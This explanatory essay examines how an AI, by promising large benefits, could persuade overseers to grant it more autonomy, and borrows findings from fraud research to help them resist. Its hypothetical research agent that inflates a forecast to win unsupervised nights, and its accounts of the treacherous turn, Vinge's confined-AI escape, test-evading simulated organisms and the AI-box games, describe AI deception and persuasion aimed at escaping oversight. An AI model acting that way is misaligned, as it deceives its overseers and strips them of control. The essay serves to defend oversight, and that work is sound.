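# How promised benefits could lead overseers to give a persuasive AI more autonomy, and how to guard against it

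## What overseers decide and how a confidence fraud works

People who oversee an AI system decide how much it may do without asking them first. A persuasive system, or a person speaking for it, might win more of that freedom by promising large benefits, much as a confidence trickster wins money. For example, a laboratory might use a research agent, an AI system that plans experiments and runs them on automated equipment. A scientist approves each experiment before it starts. The agent asks to run experiments overnight without approval and says this will bring a treatment forward by a year.

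The promise may well be true, but a system aiming to end its supervision would make the same promise even if it had no treatment to offer. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) analyses the general worry as "persuasion undermining control", meaning AI communication that may sway human decisions in ways that weaken oversight and could at worst leave AI systems running outside human control, with little or no way to regain it.

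### Overseers and grants of autonomy

An overseer is a person or body with the power to widen or narrow what an AI system may do without approval. In the laboratory, this could be the engineer who configures the agent's permissions, the manager who decides which experiments need a signature, the board that sets the budget, or a regulator who can stop the work. The engineer may know exactly which commands the agent can run but very little about the treatment, while the board hears a lot about the treatment and may never see a command.

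*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has little autonomy. The paper's scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs everything. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when a specified risky step needs approval, and an observer can only monitor. The scientist who signs off on experiments is roughly an approver. Overnight she would become an observer, but she would be asleep and so not monitoring the agent.

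Such scales go back to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels of automation in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) covers agents that organisations build for themselves. It adopts the five newer levels and calls for stricter governance as the level rises.

Feng and colleagues keep autonomy apart from agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent with nothing but a calculator may run all day unsupervised, and one with many tools may stop constantly to ask for feedback. An overseer has to watch both, because a request can go after either. A grant of autonomy, in the broad sense that oversight needs, is therefore any decision that lets an AI system act with less human approval, more resources or wider access. The research agent could ask for quite a few:

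- permission to skip the sign-off, for every experiment or only for some kinds
- a larger budget for reagents or computing
- access to something new, such as patient records or the open internet
- a longer run before anyone looks at the results, say a week instead of a night
- authority over other systems, such as the agent that orders supplies

These add up, and the wording of a request can hide the total. A night of unsupervised work with a fixed list of reagents is a modest grant of autonomy. Adding an open purchasing account and control of the ordering agent makes the grant much bigger, though both requests would be for "overnight" work.

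Not all such decisions go through formal approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions between people and agents, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working autonomously for longer. Much of that increase presumably comes from decisions individual users make during ordinary work.

### What makes a fraud a confidence fraud

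The term "confidence man" probably goes back to William Thompson, a well-dressed New Yorker of the late 1840s. He would greet a wealthy stranger as if they knew each other, chat for a while, ask whether the stranger had the confidence to lend him a watch, and then leave with it.

In a confidence fraud, the deceiver first wins the victim's trust, and the victim then willingly hands over something of value. Barak Orbach and Lindsey Huang's 2018 article *Con Men and Their Enablers*, in a passage reproduced on the website This Is Common Sense, describes confidence games as exploiting errors of judgment to bring about voluntary exchanges that benefit only one side.

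Fraud in general is harder to define. *Framework for a Taxonomy of Fraud* (Beals, DeLiema and Deevy, 2015) gives a definition intended for use in a national crime survey. It requires a deceiver who knowingly misleads the victim, for monetary gain, about promised goods, services or other benefits. The benefits may be nonexistent, unnecessary, deliberately distorted, or never intended to be provided. The paper's working test is whether the victim entered a transaction that no reasonable person would have accepted after hearing the truth.

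They leave out identity theft, since nobody persuades the victim of a stolen card number to do anything. Similarly, an AI agent that got its unsupervised nights by exploiting a software flaw would be a computer security problem. Persuasion matters when an overseer who has the authority to refuse agrees to give the agent more autonomy.

Beals and colleagues also try to keep ordinary overselling out of their definition of fraud, but admit that the line is often hard to draw. *Fraud the Basics* (Stanford Center on Longevity, 2017) points out that fraudsters persuade people with the same tactics as legitimate sellers. So an overseer who notices enthusiasm, urgency or flattery in a request learns little about whether the promise behind it is sound.

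The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses for 2025 at $929 million in its "Confidence/Romance" category and $8.6 billion for investment fraud. Research on who falls for fraud and how scammers lure them is only just emerging, according to *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a review of the field.

### Three stages, and the decisions that match them

The best-documented current example is the romance-baiting scam, in which a fraudster builds a relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. It is also called pig butchering, a name many researchers avoid as dehumanising. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them trafficked into the work, and five victims. It divides the scam into first contact (Hook), trust-building (Line) and extraction (Sinker).

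In the Hook stage, operators send messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, and screen whoever answers. One trafficked worker described having to learn a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, after which the team decided whether to continue. Operators drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep voicing doubts.

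The corresponding decisions in oversight are whether to adopt a system, what to tell it, and who receives its proposals. The comparison is loose, because the laboratory sought out the agent and nobody screened the laboratory for gullibility. But a system used at a thousand organisations puts its proposals before a thousand sets of overseers, and the most willing will approve them first, whether or not anyone planned it.

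The Line stage takes weeks or months. Operators write to the victim every day, mirror the victim's interests, and pose as someone attractive and self-made who knows about investing. The laboratory's equivalent is the period of supervised work, when the scientist overseeing the agent decides what counts as a track record. That means deciding how many experiments it should include, of what kind, and how similar they should be to the ones the agent would run alone. The scientist is in a better position than the scam victim, who has little means of checking an invented persona. The agent's experiments really happened, and the scientist can rerun them and read the logs.

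In the next stage, extraction, senior staff take over and bring the victim onto a fraudulent investment platform, usually with some early payouts. Then they press for larger and more urgent sums. A victim who tries to withdraw money meets invented fees, frozen accounts or "system errors". In the AI case, the counterpart to extraction is the grant of autonomy and every later request to extend it. Overseers may also struggle to withdraw that autonomy, even if no one obstructs them. After three months of night runs, the laboratory may have planned its staffing and its promises to funders around them, making the sign-off hard to restore.

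In a Myanmar scam division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff worked on Hook and Line. The other 13% handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and technical infrastructure. Most of the labour, then, goes into making the final request seem reasonable before it arrives. A language model can do this work; in the researchers' own experiment, one won more trust than human partners did. An approval process that examines only the final request therefore overlooks the earlier persuasion, where the syndicates put most of their effort.

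### Where the comparison breaks down

The benefit an AI promises may be real. By definition, a fraud victim who refuses an offer loses nothing of value, so "never accept" is an excellent rule against fraudsters. If the laboratory followed the same rule, patients could wait an extra year for the benefit. Any methods overseers borrow from fraud prevention must therefore still let them accept an offer.

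The system may also be honest. Fraud, as Beals and colleagues define it, requires someone who knowingly deceives, and several different situations can produce the same request for more autonomy.

The agent may be deceptive, writing that the project will finish a year sooner when its own calculations show three weeks, because it wants the nights for some other purpose. Or it may be honest but wrong. It worked out that experiments would finish twice as fast and assumed the whole project would speed up in proportion, but most of the wait is for clinical trials, in which it has no part. Or the agent may have promised nothing and only reported that the equipment stands idle for fourteen hours a day. The project lead turned this into a year saved for a funding application, and the head of department repeated the figure to the board. By the time the request came up for approval, everyone remembered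 the figure, but nobody could find the calculation behind it.

Only the deceptive agent resembles Thompson asking for the watch. In each case, though, the laboratory reduces supervision and gets much less than it expected, and a safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent another. An honesty test could clear the agent but miss its bad forecast. Neither that test nor a careful review of the agent's forecasts would catch a number that a manager made up. The working test, without the question of intent, is probably the part of the study of fraud that applies best here: would a reasonable overseer still have agreed after learning everything there was to find out?

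The comparison is also imperfect because authority and money are not recovered in the same way. Stolen money can be counted and is sometimes returned. Techlicious reports that in 2025 the FBI's recovery team took on almost 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and froze $679 million (58%) of it. Authority is probably easier to recover when the agent has only run a night of routine experiments, since an engineer can restore the sign-off in a minute. But restoring the sign-off doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime, such as copying records, changing code or giving instructions to other systems. Some grants of authority also let the agent obtain more authority or obstruct its removal. How recoverable a grant is depends on what it allows, which overseers can't judge from the promised benefit.

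### Older arguments about a confined AI

Writers on AI worried about this exchange long before AI agents could request anything. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge responded to Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and use only their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. At that ratio, three years of the prisoner's planning would take about a minute and a half of the masters' time. The speed difference is speculative, but the method is the same as in the laboratory example, because the advice works by being useful to the people who receive it.

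The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a quieter route in 2014, in which an AI is released because it behaved well while being watched in a restricted environment. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes the passage at length. Bostrom argued that this good behaviour cannot show whether a system is friendly, because behaving well serves friendly and unfriendly systems alike while they are confined. An unfriendly system would show itself only once it was too strong for anyone to stop, a reversal he called the treacherous turn. The argument applies only to a system that can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it. If an agent is honest but error-prone, a long supervised record is good evidence of how often it errs.

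Recognising a test does not take much intelligence. Muehlhauser retells how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Rates held steady, then began to climb. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's inputs. Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, but the organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the running population. Nothing in the program intended to deceive anyone, which is a reason for overseers not to focus on detecting intent.

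In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested whether he could persuade people to release a confined AI. He played the AI in two private text chats, each at least two hours long, and his opponents, who had said that no AI could talk them into releasing it, played the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for not releasing him. Both gatekeepers let him out. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible* traces the games to a question he had often heard, which was why people couldn't simply keep an AI isolated in a computer. The standard reply was that "Humans are not secure systems" and a superintelligence would just persuade its keeper to release it.

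This is weak evidence, because the players kept the conversations secret and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal". The rules he wrote down after the second game are more informative than the score. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player may reply that it has provided one, and both players must assume that the cure is genuine. The AI player also supplies the results of any test, so the gatekeeper cannot object that the cure killed the patients. There is only one gatekeeper, who may not consult real friends or insist on a committee. The rules thus assume in the AI's favour what a real laboratory would most want to check, and they exclude the colleagues who might check it. This makes the game a fair model of a manager deciding alone, but not of a drug regulator.

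Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes. By his account, quoted in the encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment*, he won the first and lost the other two. He wrote that these opponents were mostly curious and did not seem sincerely convinced that they couldn't be persuaded. Five games are far too few to show that certainty makes a gatekeeper easier to beat, but there is no sign in them that certainty helps the gatekeeper.

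## Which people are exploited, and why expertise does not protect them

Yudkowsky played against five people at most, while fraud researchers have surveyed thousands. Their results bear on whether an educated scientist who knows the subject will see through a bad offer, as a laboratory could easily assume.

### How often fraudsters call

In 2012 the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, an American investor-protection body, commissioned a survey of adults aged 40 and over. The survey described nine kinds of offer that are often fraudulent, such as oil and gas investments and free-lunch seminars, without calling them frauds. For each one, respondents said whether anyone had ever approached them with it, whether they had accepted, and whether they had lost a significant amount of money. Christine Kieffer and Gary Mottola analysed answers from 1,573 people in a chapter of *Financial Decision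 Making and Retirement Security in an Aging World*, edited by Mitchell, Hammond and Utkus (2017). They counted the 10% who had lost money on at least one offer as victims.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 10 people in 100 lose money, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. College graduates had an odds ratio of 1.42 compared with everyone else, so if 10% of non-graduates were victims, about 13.6% of graduates would be.

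Kieffer and Mottola ran the analysis three times, adding more information about each person. An asterisk marks a ratio that chance alone would rarely produce (p < 0.05).

| | Personal characteristics only | Attitudes and knowledge added | Solicitations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | 1.42* | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Household income of $50,000 or more | 1.58* | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Male | 1.72* | 1.3 | 1.02 |
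| Each ten years of age | 1.31* | 1.4* | 1.16 |
| Each correct answer on financial literacy | – | 1.4* | 1.19* |
| Each further type of solicitation | – | – | 1.85* |

Adjusting for financial literacy, debt, willingness to take risks and how appealing people found typical fraudulent sales lines had already reduced the college ratio to about 1.2. Adjusting for how many of the nine offers each person had received as well reduced it to 1.00. Graduates lost money more often than other people, but no more often than similar people who had received as many kinds of offer.

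This is why researchers distinguish targeting, or how often fraudsters approach someone, from how easily they deceive that person. Each additional type of solicitation a person received multiplied their odds of being a victim by 1.85. For someone with a 10% chance, one more type would raise it to about 17%, while three more types would raise it from 10% to about 41%. In a separate analysis of 1,721 respondents, graduates received 33% more types of solicitation than non-graduates, men 36% more than women, and people in the higher income group 26% more than the rest. Fraudsters can find out a person's education, sex and income fairly easily, and may take each as a sign that the person has money.

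The 1.85 figure probably overstates the effect of one more pitch. The survey asked about losses only if a respondent recalled an approach, so anyone who recalled none was automatically counted as a non-victim. Some approaches may also have come after the loss. *The psychology of scams* (2009), written by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, the British consumer regulator, describes a "suckers list" that brings past victims to the attention of other scammers. Comparing only people who had received an approach would be a fairer test of who is easier to deceive.

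Victims also do things that bring them more offers. *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (DeLiema, Shadel and colleagues, 2020) used telephone interviews to compare 214 victims of investment fraud with 813 general investors. The victims were older, more often male and more materialistic. They traded shares more often and bought more investments through unsolicited calls, emails, television advertisements and free-lunch seminars. They were less likely to act on a recommendation from someone they knew.

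AARP, an American organisation for older people whose database supplied the victims, published some of the percentages:

- 42% of victims made five or more investment decisions a year, against 11% of general investors.
- 58% received at least one investment sales call a month, against 32%.
- 60% agreed that acquiring money is among life's most important achievements, against 41%.
- 48% agreed that the most profitable returns often come from investments the government doesn't regulate, against 30%.

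The gap in trading is the largest. Someone who makes five investment decisions a year has more chances to make a bad one than someone who makes one, even if both are equally careful each time. The gaps in attitude are harder to interpret because the interviews took place after the fraud, and losing their savings may well lead people to think more about money.

### Different frauds, different victims

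In *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud*, Shadel and Pak (2007) surveyed 80 known victims of investment fraud, 80 of lottery fraud and 160 people who said they had never been victims. The two groups of victims differed so much that an average across both would describe few of them. The investment victims were more likely than non-victims to be married men with a college degree, a higher income and a better grasp of finance. The lottery victims were more likely to be widowed women who lived alone, earned less than $30,000 a year and knew less about finance.

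Age follows a similar pattern. The research gathered in *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* links older people with technical-support and sweepstakes scams, and younger adults with online shopping and fake job scams. Complaint records suggest that older victims lose more per incident, but recent surveys cast doubt on that too.

Studies disagree about how education and income relate to fraud victimization, which may be partly because they mix different kinds of fraud together. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that people in households earning £50,000 were almost twice as likely to report being victims as those in households earning under £10,000. Hyde and Gibson found the same rate, 17%, at the bottom and the top of the income scale, and a Dutch survey found no relationship between income and victimization. A survey of nearly 30,000 Europeans linked more schooling with more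 fraud. But when Wood and colleagues showed people a sweepstakes letter modelled on real scams, the better educated were less willing to respond. Yu and colleagues contacted 644 older Americans about a breach of their accounts at a fictitious government agency. About 16% handed over private information, and education made no difference.

Three teams used the same Chinese household survey to study financial literacy and fraud, and reached different results. Wei and colleagues found that people with higher literacy were better at detecting fraud. Du and Chen found a U-shaped relationship between literacy and victimisation, with the most victims at the low and high ends. Fan and Yu found that higher literacy predicted more victimisation. At least some of these findings are compatible, because people who understand finance may recognise more frauds and still fall for more of them if enough extra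 frauds reach them.

### Knowing a field and knowing its frauds

The Exeter psychologists reported that victims often knew more than average about the area in which they were cheated. People who played legitimate lotteries fell for fake ones, and people with some experience of investing fell for fake investments. One man said he hadn't doubted an alternative-fuel scheme because "I've been in the industry a number of years".

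That finding came mainly from interviews with 25 people who had lost money. There was no comparison group, so the interviews can't show that victims knew more than people who turned down the same offers. Shadel and Pak provide better evidence. Their investment victims scored higher on basic financial literacy than non-victims, and the result held up in a second survey of 125 victims and 258 non-victims. But victims in the second survey were worse at recognising the lines that fraudsters use in their pitches.

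*In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) separates the two kinds of knowledge more clearly. This Dutch survey of 2,864 people about eleven kinds of fraud distinguishes field knowledge, such as how bond markets work, from fraud knowledge, such as how a fake bond seller operates. Among 958 people who had met a fraud attempt and escaped, 69% said they had recognised the fraud. People who gave this kind of answer were less likely to be victims, by a factor of 0.43.

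Every other strategy, including distrust and looking for more information, was associated with a higher likelihood of victimisation. Checking an offer probably doesn't make people easier to cheat. People who recognise a fraud at once have no need to check, so those who do check are already unsure. The answers were also people's own explanations of their behaviour after the fact, and "I recognised it" is easy to say once an offer has turned out to be a fraud.

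The same problem affects the other surprising result in the Office of Fair Trading report, that victims put more effort than non-victims into analysing the offer. That result rests on two questionnaires with 103 and 116 usable replies, of which only about a tenth came from victims. The psychologists' explanation is that many non-victims throw scams away unread, and so make less effort than a victim who studies the offer. The questionnaires could not settle whether thinking harder helps people who have already decided to take an offer seriously.

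Earlier research by the regulator had found that a scam victim had a 30% chance of falling for another scam within twelve months. To study this, the Exeter team posted 10,000 simulated prize letters to members of the public with a questionnaire about their reactions. Half the mailings were identified as research from the start, and the other half looked real, with the explanation inside. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who had responded to a scam before rated their intention to respond at about 3 in both versions, while everyone else averaged about 1.

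Fewer than one in ten recipients returned a usable questionnaire, so the 15% or so who admitted falling for an earlier scam may not represent the public. Still, the gap was far larger than any the researchers produced by changing the letters. They concluded that these people were unusually open to persuasion but not generally poor decision-makers, and that some may have had successful business or professional careers.

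### Why victims might know more than other people

The most popular of several explanations for the link between knowledge and investment fraud is overconfidence, meaning being more confident in one's judgement than its measured accuracy justifies. Someone who knows the stock market may feel able to judge any share offer and so stop looking for warning signs. Gamble and colleagues found that older Americans who were overconfident about their financial knowledge were more susceptible to fraud, and Scheibe and colleagues found that confident older adults were more likely to believe deceptive telemarketing. But Kieffer and Mottola point out that researchers had not shown that overconfidence connects literacy to fraud, and it could be a risk for knowledgeable and ignorant people alike.

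The evidence for targeting is better. In Kieffer and Mottola's analysis, the odds ratio for each correct answer on a five-question finance quiz fell from 1.4 to 1.19 once they adjusted for solicitations. Over five correct answers, 1.19 still compounds to about 2.4, but the estimate only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also counted only the types of offer a person had received, so one call about an oil well counted the same as fifty. A better count might remove more of the link.

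Wealth is hard to separate from targeting because fraudsters look for people with money. Once the analysis accounts for solicitations, a household income above $50,000 makes almost no difference. But income is a poor measure of savings, since a retired couple could have a modest income and a large pension fund. The analysis also left out how often people invest. Someone who has never bought a share is unlikely to lose money on a fake one, and the finance quiz may partly measure whether people invest at all.

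Reporting could also produce a false link between education and victimization if educated people are readier to admit a loss. When Shadel and Pak asked known victims of investment fraud simply whether anyone had defrauded them, only 10–20% said yes. A more detailed series of questions raised this to 62%. A survey that relies on victims identifying themselves may therefore miss most of them. Shadel and Pak avoided this by starting from known victims, and still found higher financial literacy among the investment victims, so willingness to admit a loss in a survey can't be the whole explanation. Educated victims could still be more likely to complain, and so to appear on the lists researchers draw from.

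Experiments remove differences in exposure by showing everyone the same offer. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* describes two, by Anderson and by Roth, in which people with better financial literacy were less willing to respond to fraudulent offers. This is consistent with knowledge giving some protection and targeting more than cancelling it out. Other experiments fit this explanation less well. Wood and colleagues found no link with numeracy, and McAlvanah and colleagues found that numerate people rated implausible advertisements as more credible. The evidence favours exposure as the main reason knowledgeable people appear among the victims. Overconfidence may also contribute, but nobody has properly tested this. Knowledge of a field may help a little with each offer, but not enough to rely on.

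### Judging whether someone is lying

People who can't check a promise often rely on whether the speaker seems honest. Experiments suggest that this impression is unreliable. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combines 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

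Better instruction is unlikely to fix this, because liars don't behave very differently from people telling the truth. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested whether judges rely on the wrong signs or whether good signs are scarce, and found that scarcity was the main problem.

Confidence doesn't show who is better at detecting lies either. In *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) combined 18 samples and found a correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Confident judges were more likely to believe people, whether or not those people were telling the truth.

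*Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* raises an important objection to the older studies, which compared judges with one another and did not test whether a judge's surest decisions are better than the same judge's hesitant ones. Suppose one scientist is usually sure and another usually doubtful, and both are right 54% of the time. Comparing them makes confidence look useless, yet each might do better than usual on the cases that feel clearest. The paper compared decisions in this way and found that high-confidence decisions were more accurate. An organisation can therefore learn something from a reviewer being unusually sure about a case, but very little from the reviewer being a confident person.

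Some studies find a stronger link even when they compare different judges. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* reports a correlation of 0.47, but among only 22 interviewers. They questioned the suspects themselves and still identified only 40% of the guilty ones. *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, a larger analysis of adults judging children's statements, reports a small positive correlation across 45 experiments, with professionals doing slightly better than others.

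Experience in a job that involves judging honesty seems to raise confidence more reliably than accuracy. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) report that detectives were more confident than students but no more accurate, and that training had raised confidence and lowered accuracy. In *Polygraph Examiners Unable To Discriminate* (2019), 83 practising examiners judged confessions by young prisoners. Half of the confessions were false, and the examiners believed 52% of the false ones.

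Having authority over others does not seem to make people more gullible, although Ulatowska and Cislak (2022), in *Power and lie detection*, expected that it would. They showed 44 managers and 44 other employees videos of mock job interviews in which half the candidates lied about their careers. The managers were more confident, as expected, but they caught 49% of the lies, against 34% for the other employees. Two further experiments, which gave participants a temporary sense of power, also found a small improvement. The managers' 49% was still no better than guessing, and their advantage probably came from suspicion, since they believed fewer candidates overall.

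People are fairly realistic about their ability to detect lies. In *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, 77% of respondents said they could detect lies, but only 20% thought they were better at it than others. About 63% rated themselves above chance, which is roughly correct if average accuracy is 54%. It would be a mistake to base a high-stakes decision on an ability that is only four percentage points better than chance.

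These experiments leave out most of what people use to detect lies in ordinary life. The judges usually watch strangers and can't ask questions or check facts. Junger and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which people recalled how they had discovered real lies. Only 15% of the lies were discovered as they were told, and 40% took more than a week to discover. Information from other people and physical evidence exposed far more lies than the liar's manner did. Access to records should therefore help, but much of the evidence may arrive after an approval meeting.

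### Scientists outside their own field

Scientists have records and instruments, but they can still be wrong about what needs checking. In 1979 the magician James Randi sent two young conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to the physicist Peter Phillips's laboratory for psychical research at Washington University in St. Louis. They posed as psychics and bent metal by sleight of hand. Randi had written to Phillips suggesting precautions against trickery, but the early tests were loose enough for the two to cheat. Their feats faded after the laboratory tightened its controls, and Randi revealed the hoax in 1983.

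This was a single case, and the laboratory existed to look for such powers, so it is weak evidence of how often scientists are fooled. But it does show a gap in a physicist's training, which covers faulty instruments and random error but not people who watch the experimenter and wait for a lapse. A conjuror who knew no physics would have known better where to look for trickery.

Familiarity with a subject does not always help either. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* opens with Charlotte Cowles, a journalist who sometimes reports on finance. Callers claiming to be from Amazon, the Federal Trade Commission and the CIA persuaded her that she was a suspect in serious crimes and that her savings were in danger. She withdrew $50,000 and gave it to a stranger for safekeeping. Her knowledge of finance was of little use because nobody had offered her an investment to judge.

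### What this suggests about overseers of AI

None of these researchers studied people who approve requests from AI systems, so applying their findings to overseers is an inference. The findings on targeting probably apply best. Just as fraudsters approach people with savings because they can hand over money, requests for more autonomy go to overseers because they can grant it, even if the system is honest and nobody has picked out a weak target. The scientist who approves experiments will hear from the research agent every day, and may also hear from its vendor and from colleagues who want faster results.

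Even a careful overseer is likely to approve an unsound request eventually if she receives enough of them. If she approves 2% of unsound requests, and each decision is independent, the chance that she has approved at least one after 50 such requests is about 64%. An organisation that wants to know how exposed its overseers are would therefore need to count the requests they receive, including reworded versions of requests they refused.

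An odds ratio of 1.00 for a college degree means that education gave no visible protection, not that educated people are easier to fool. Replacing the scientist with someone who knows less chemistry would be a mistake, because she can catch a dangerous reaction that a board member would miss. But the promise to bring a treatment forward by a year also depends on clinical trials, regulators and the agent's forecasting record, and she may know little about any of them. After finding the chemistry sound, she could easily be too confident in the promised timeline.

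Overseers may do better than fraud victims because they make these decisions at work, usually with colleagues nearby, and can take their time. Cowles's callers, by contrast, told her to speak to no one, and some of the victims in the Exeter interviews hid their plans from their families because they expected an objection. An overseer who decides alone, late in the day and based on a good impression, loses most of these advantages.

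The differences between lottery and investment victims also suggest that vulnerability won't be limited to one type of overseer. The board may approve a request because of the promised treatment, while an engineer who doubts that promise may readily approve the same request in order to be interrupted less at night.

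## How a large promised payoff changes the decision

When a board hears that letting the AI run experiments overnight will bring a treatment forward by a year, giving up sign-off on each experiment can start to seem minor. Fraud researchers call this phantom fixation, in which people focus on a large promised reward, so that what they give up to pursue it seems small. The Office of Fair Trading report notes that the reward is often money but can also be a cure.

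### Phantom fixation in fraudsters' pitches

In 2006 the Consumer Fraud Research Group counted how often ten influence tactics appeared in 128 full transcripts, drawn from a collection of 650 undercover recordings of fraud pitches. The most common was phantom fixation, the promise of a large payoff, as Kieffer and Mottola report in their chapter for Mitchell and colleagues. It appeared more often than scarcity (the offer ends today) and source credibility (the seller belongs to a respected firm). In a typical line, the seller says that an investment can't return less than 50% a year and that most investors are making over 110%.

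The count shows which tactics fraudsters use, but those tactics may not be effective. The recordings covered seven kinds of scam, including lotteries and sweepstakes, and a lottery scam almost has to mention a prize. Fraudsters may also copy one another. In the Exeter psychologists' questionnaires, victims were more prone than non-victims to nearly every error of judgement listed, but excitement about a reward didn't distinguish the two groups any better than the other errors did.

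One person in the Exeter interviews lost about £6,000 to a racing tipster, half in fees and half in losing bets. The tipster asked for a deposit at the start, with the balance due only after he had made his customer a profit of £250,000, and he sent a page of past winners as proof. The interviewee remembered thinking, "if just one of them came in for me, I'd be quite happy". Even when counting on a single winning bet rather than a fortune, the interviewee still found the offer attractive.

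Other victims knew that something was wrong with the offer but sent money anyway, seeing it as a small gamble on the slim chance that the offer was genuine. A board member could reason in the same way about the research agent, thinking that the year is surely exaggerated but that even two months would justify a few unsupervised nights. This feels sceptical, but the board member reached the lower figure by discounting a number that someone else chose.

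### What the prize experiments found

The Exeter team sent 10,000 simulated prize letters to test whether a bigger prize draws more people in. The eight versions varied in whether the prize was very large or moderate, whether the letter looked official or plain, and whether it included wording meant to stir strong feelings. The team received 422 usable replies to the letters openly marked as research, and 525 to those that hid the explanation inside.

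People who knew from the start that the letter was research said they would be more likely to respond to the larger prize. Most of this effect came from people who had answered a scam before. Among people who were first shown the letter as a real offer, the size of the prize made no overall difference. Their intention to respond was highest when the letter had both an official look and emotional wording, or neither. The psychologists found this pattern hard to explain.

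The psychologists thought responses to the disguised letters were closer to real behaviour, and that responses to the open ones showed only what people believe would sway them. If so, people are poor judges of what persuades them. But the experiment doesn't prove that the size of the prize is irrelevant. It tested only two sizes, and even the people who got the disguised letter had read the explanation before they filled in the questionnaire. A moderate prize may already hold someone's attention, so a larger one may add little.

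*Why are there so many suckers?* (Wood, 2018) describes another pair of experiments, on the cost of claiming a prize. Wood and her colleagues studied 25 letters that had worked for real scammers, then wrote one of their own, which told readers that they were "already a winner" and gave them a number to call. Of 211 participants, who knew they were in an experiment, 48% were at least somewhat willing to call.

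The researchers then showed letters to another 291 people, and some of the letters asked for an activation fee of $5 or $100. About a quarter of the people asked for a fee were still somewhat willing to call, including more than a fifth of those asked for $100. About 60% of participants thought the letter was probably a scam. *Mass marketing scams*, an account from the University of Plymouth, which was involved in the research, quotes Wood as saying that the size of the fee made no difference, although it gives the two fees as $5 and $10. Such a result would fit phantom fixation, since even a small fee reminds people that there is a cost.

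Wood and her colleagues didn't vary the prize, so they can't say whether a larger one would have drawn more calls. The best predictors of willingness to call were high perceived benefits and low perceived risks, but people who already wanted to call may have rated the benefits highly for that reason. Together, the two sets of experiments support the idea that a promised reward makes people discount a risk they have noticed, though they give much weaker support to the idea that doubling the reward doubles the effect.

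### Why a large enough promise passes any fixed test

A careful overseer who feels no excitement at all can still have a problem with large promises, because it arises from the arithmetic of weighing benefits against risks. Let *q* be the probability that a promise is true, *B* the benefit if it is true, and *L* the loss from misplaced trust if it is false. Refusing leaves things as they are, which counts as zero. Saying yes brings *B* with probability *q* and costs *L* with probability 1 − *q*. An expected-value rule, which weights each outcome by its probability, therefore says yes when

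*qB* > (1 − *q*)*L*

Adding *qL* to both sides gives *q*(*B* + *L*) > *L*, and dividing by *B* + *L* gives the threshold:

*q* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

The table keeps the loss at 100 and changes only the promised benefit.

| Promised benefit *B* | Loss *L* | Probability needed to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 99,900 | 100 | 0.001 |

The request in the third row is fifty times easier to approve than the one in the first, and the proposer only had to change a number. Suppose an overseer gives every unsupported promise a 5% chance of being true. She refuses any promise below 1,900 and approves any above it. If she allows only a 0.1% chance, the proposer needs to promise a little over 99,900. For any fixed probability above zero, a large enough promise will win her approval.

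The same calculation explains why someone might answer Wood's letter while believing it to be a scam. The promised prize in the Plymouth account is $25,000. After a $100 fee the winner would gain $24,900, so by the rule it is worth paying if the chance that the letter is genuine exceeds 100/25,000, or 1 in 250. Even a person who is 99% sure it is a scam would therefore pay. With a $5 fee, the threshold drops to 1 in 5,000.

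The real chance of a payoff is practically zero, and the fee is only part of the loss. Wood notes that people overestimate their ability to back out later, and that anyone who responds may be approached relentlessly afterwards. The tipster's customer, too, lost as much on the bets as on the fees. An overseer makes the same mistake if she thinks a bad night of experiments is the only harm from misplaced trust, because the agent will also have had access to the ordering system for a night.

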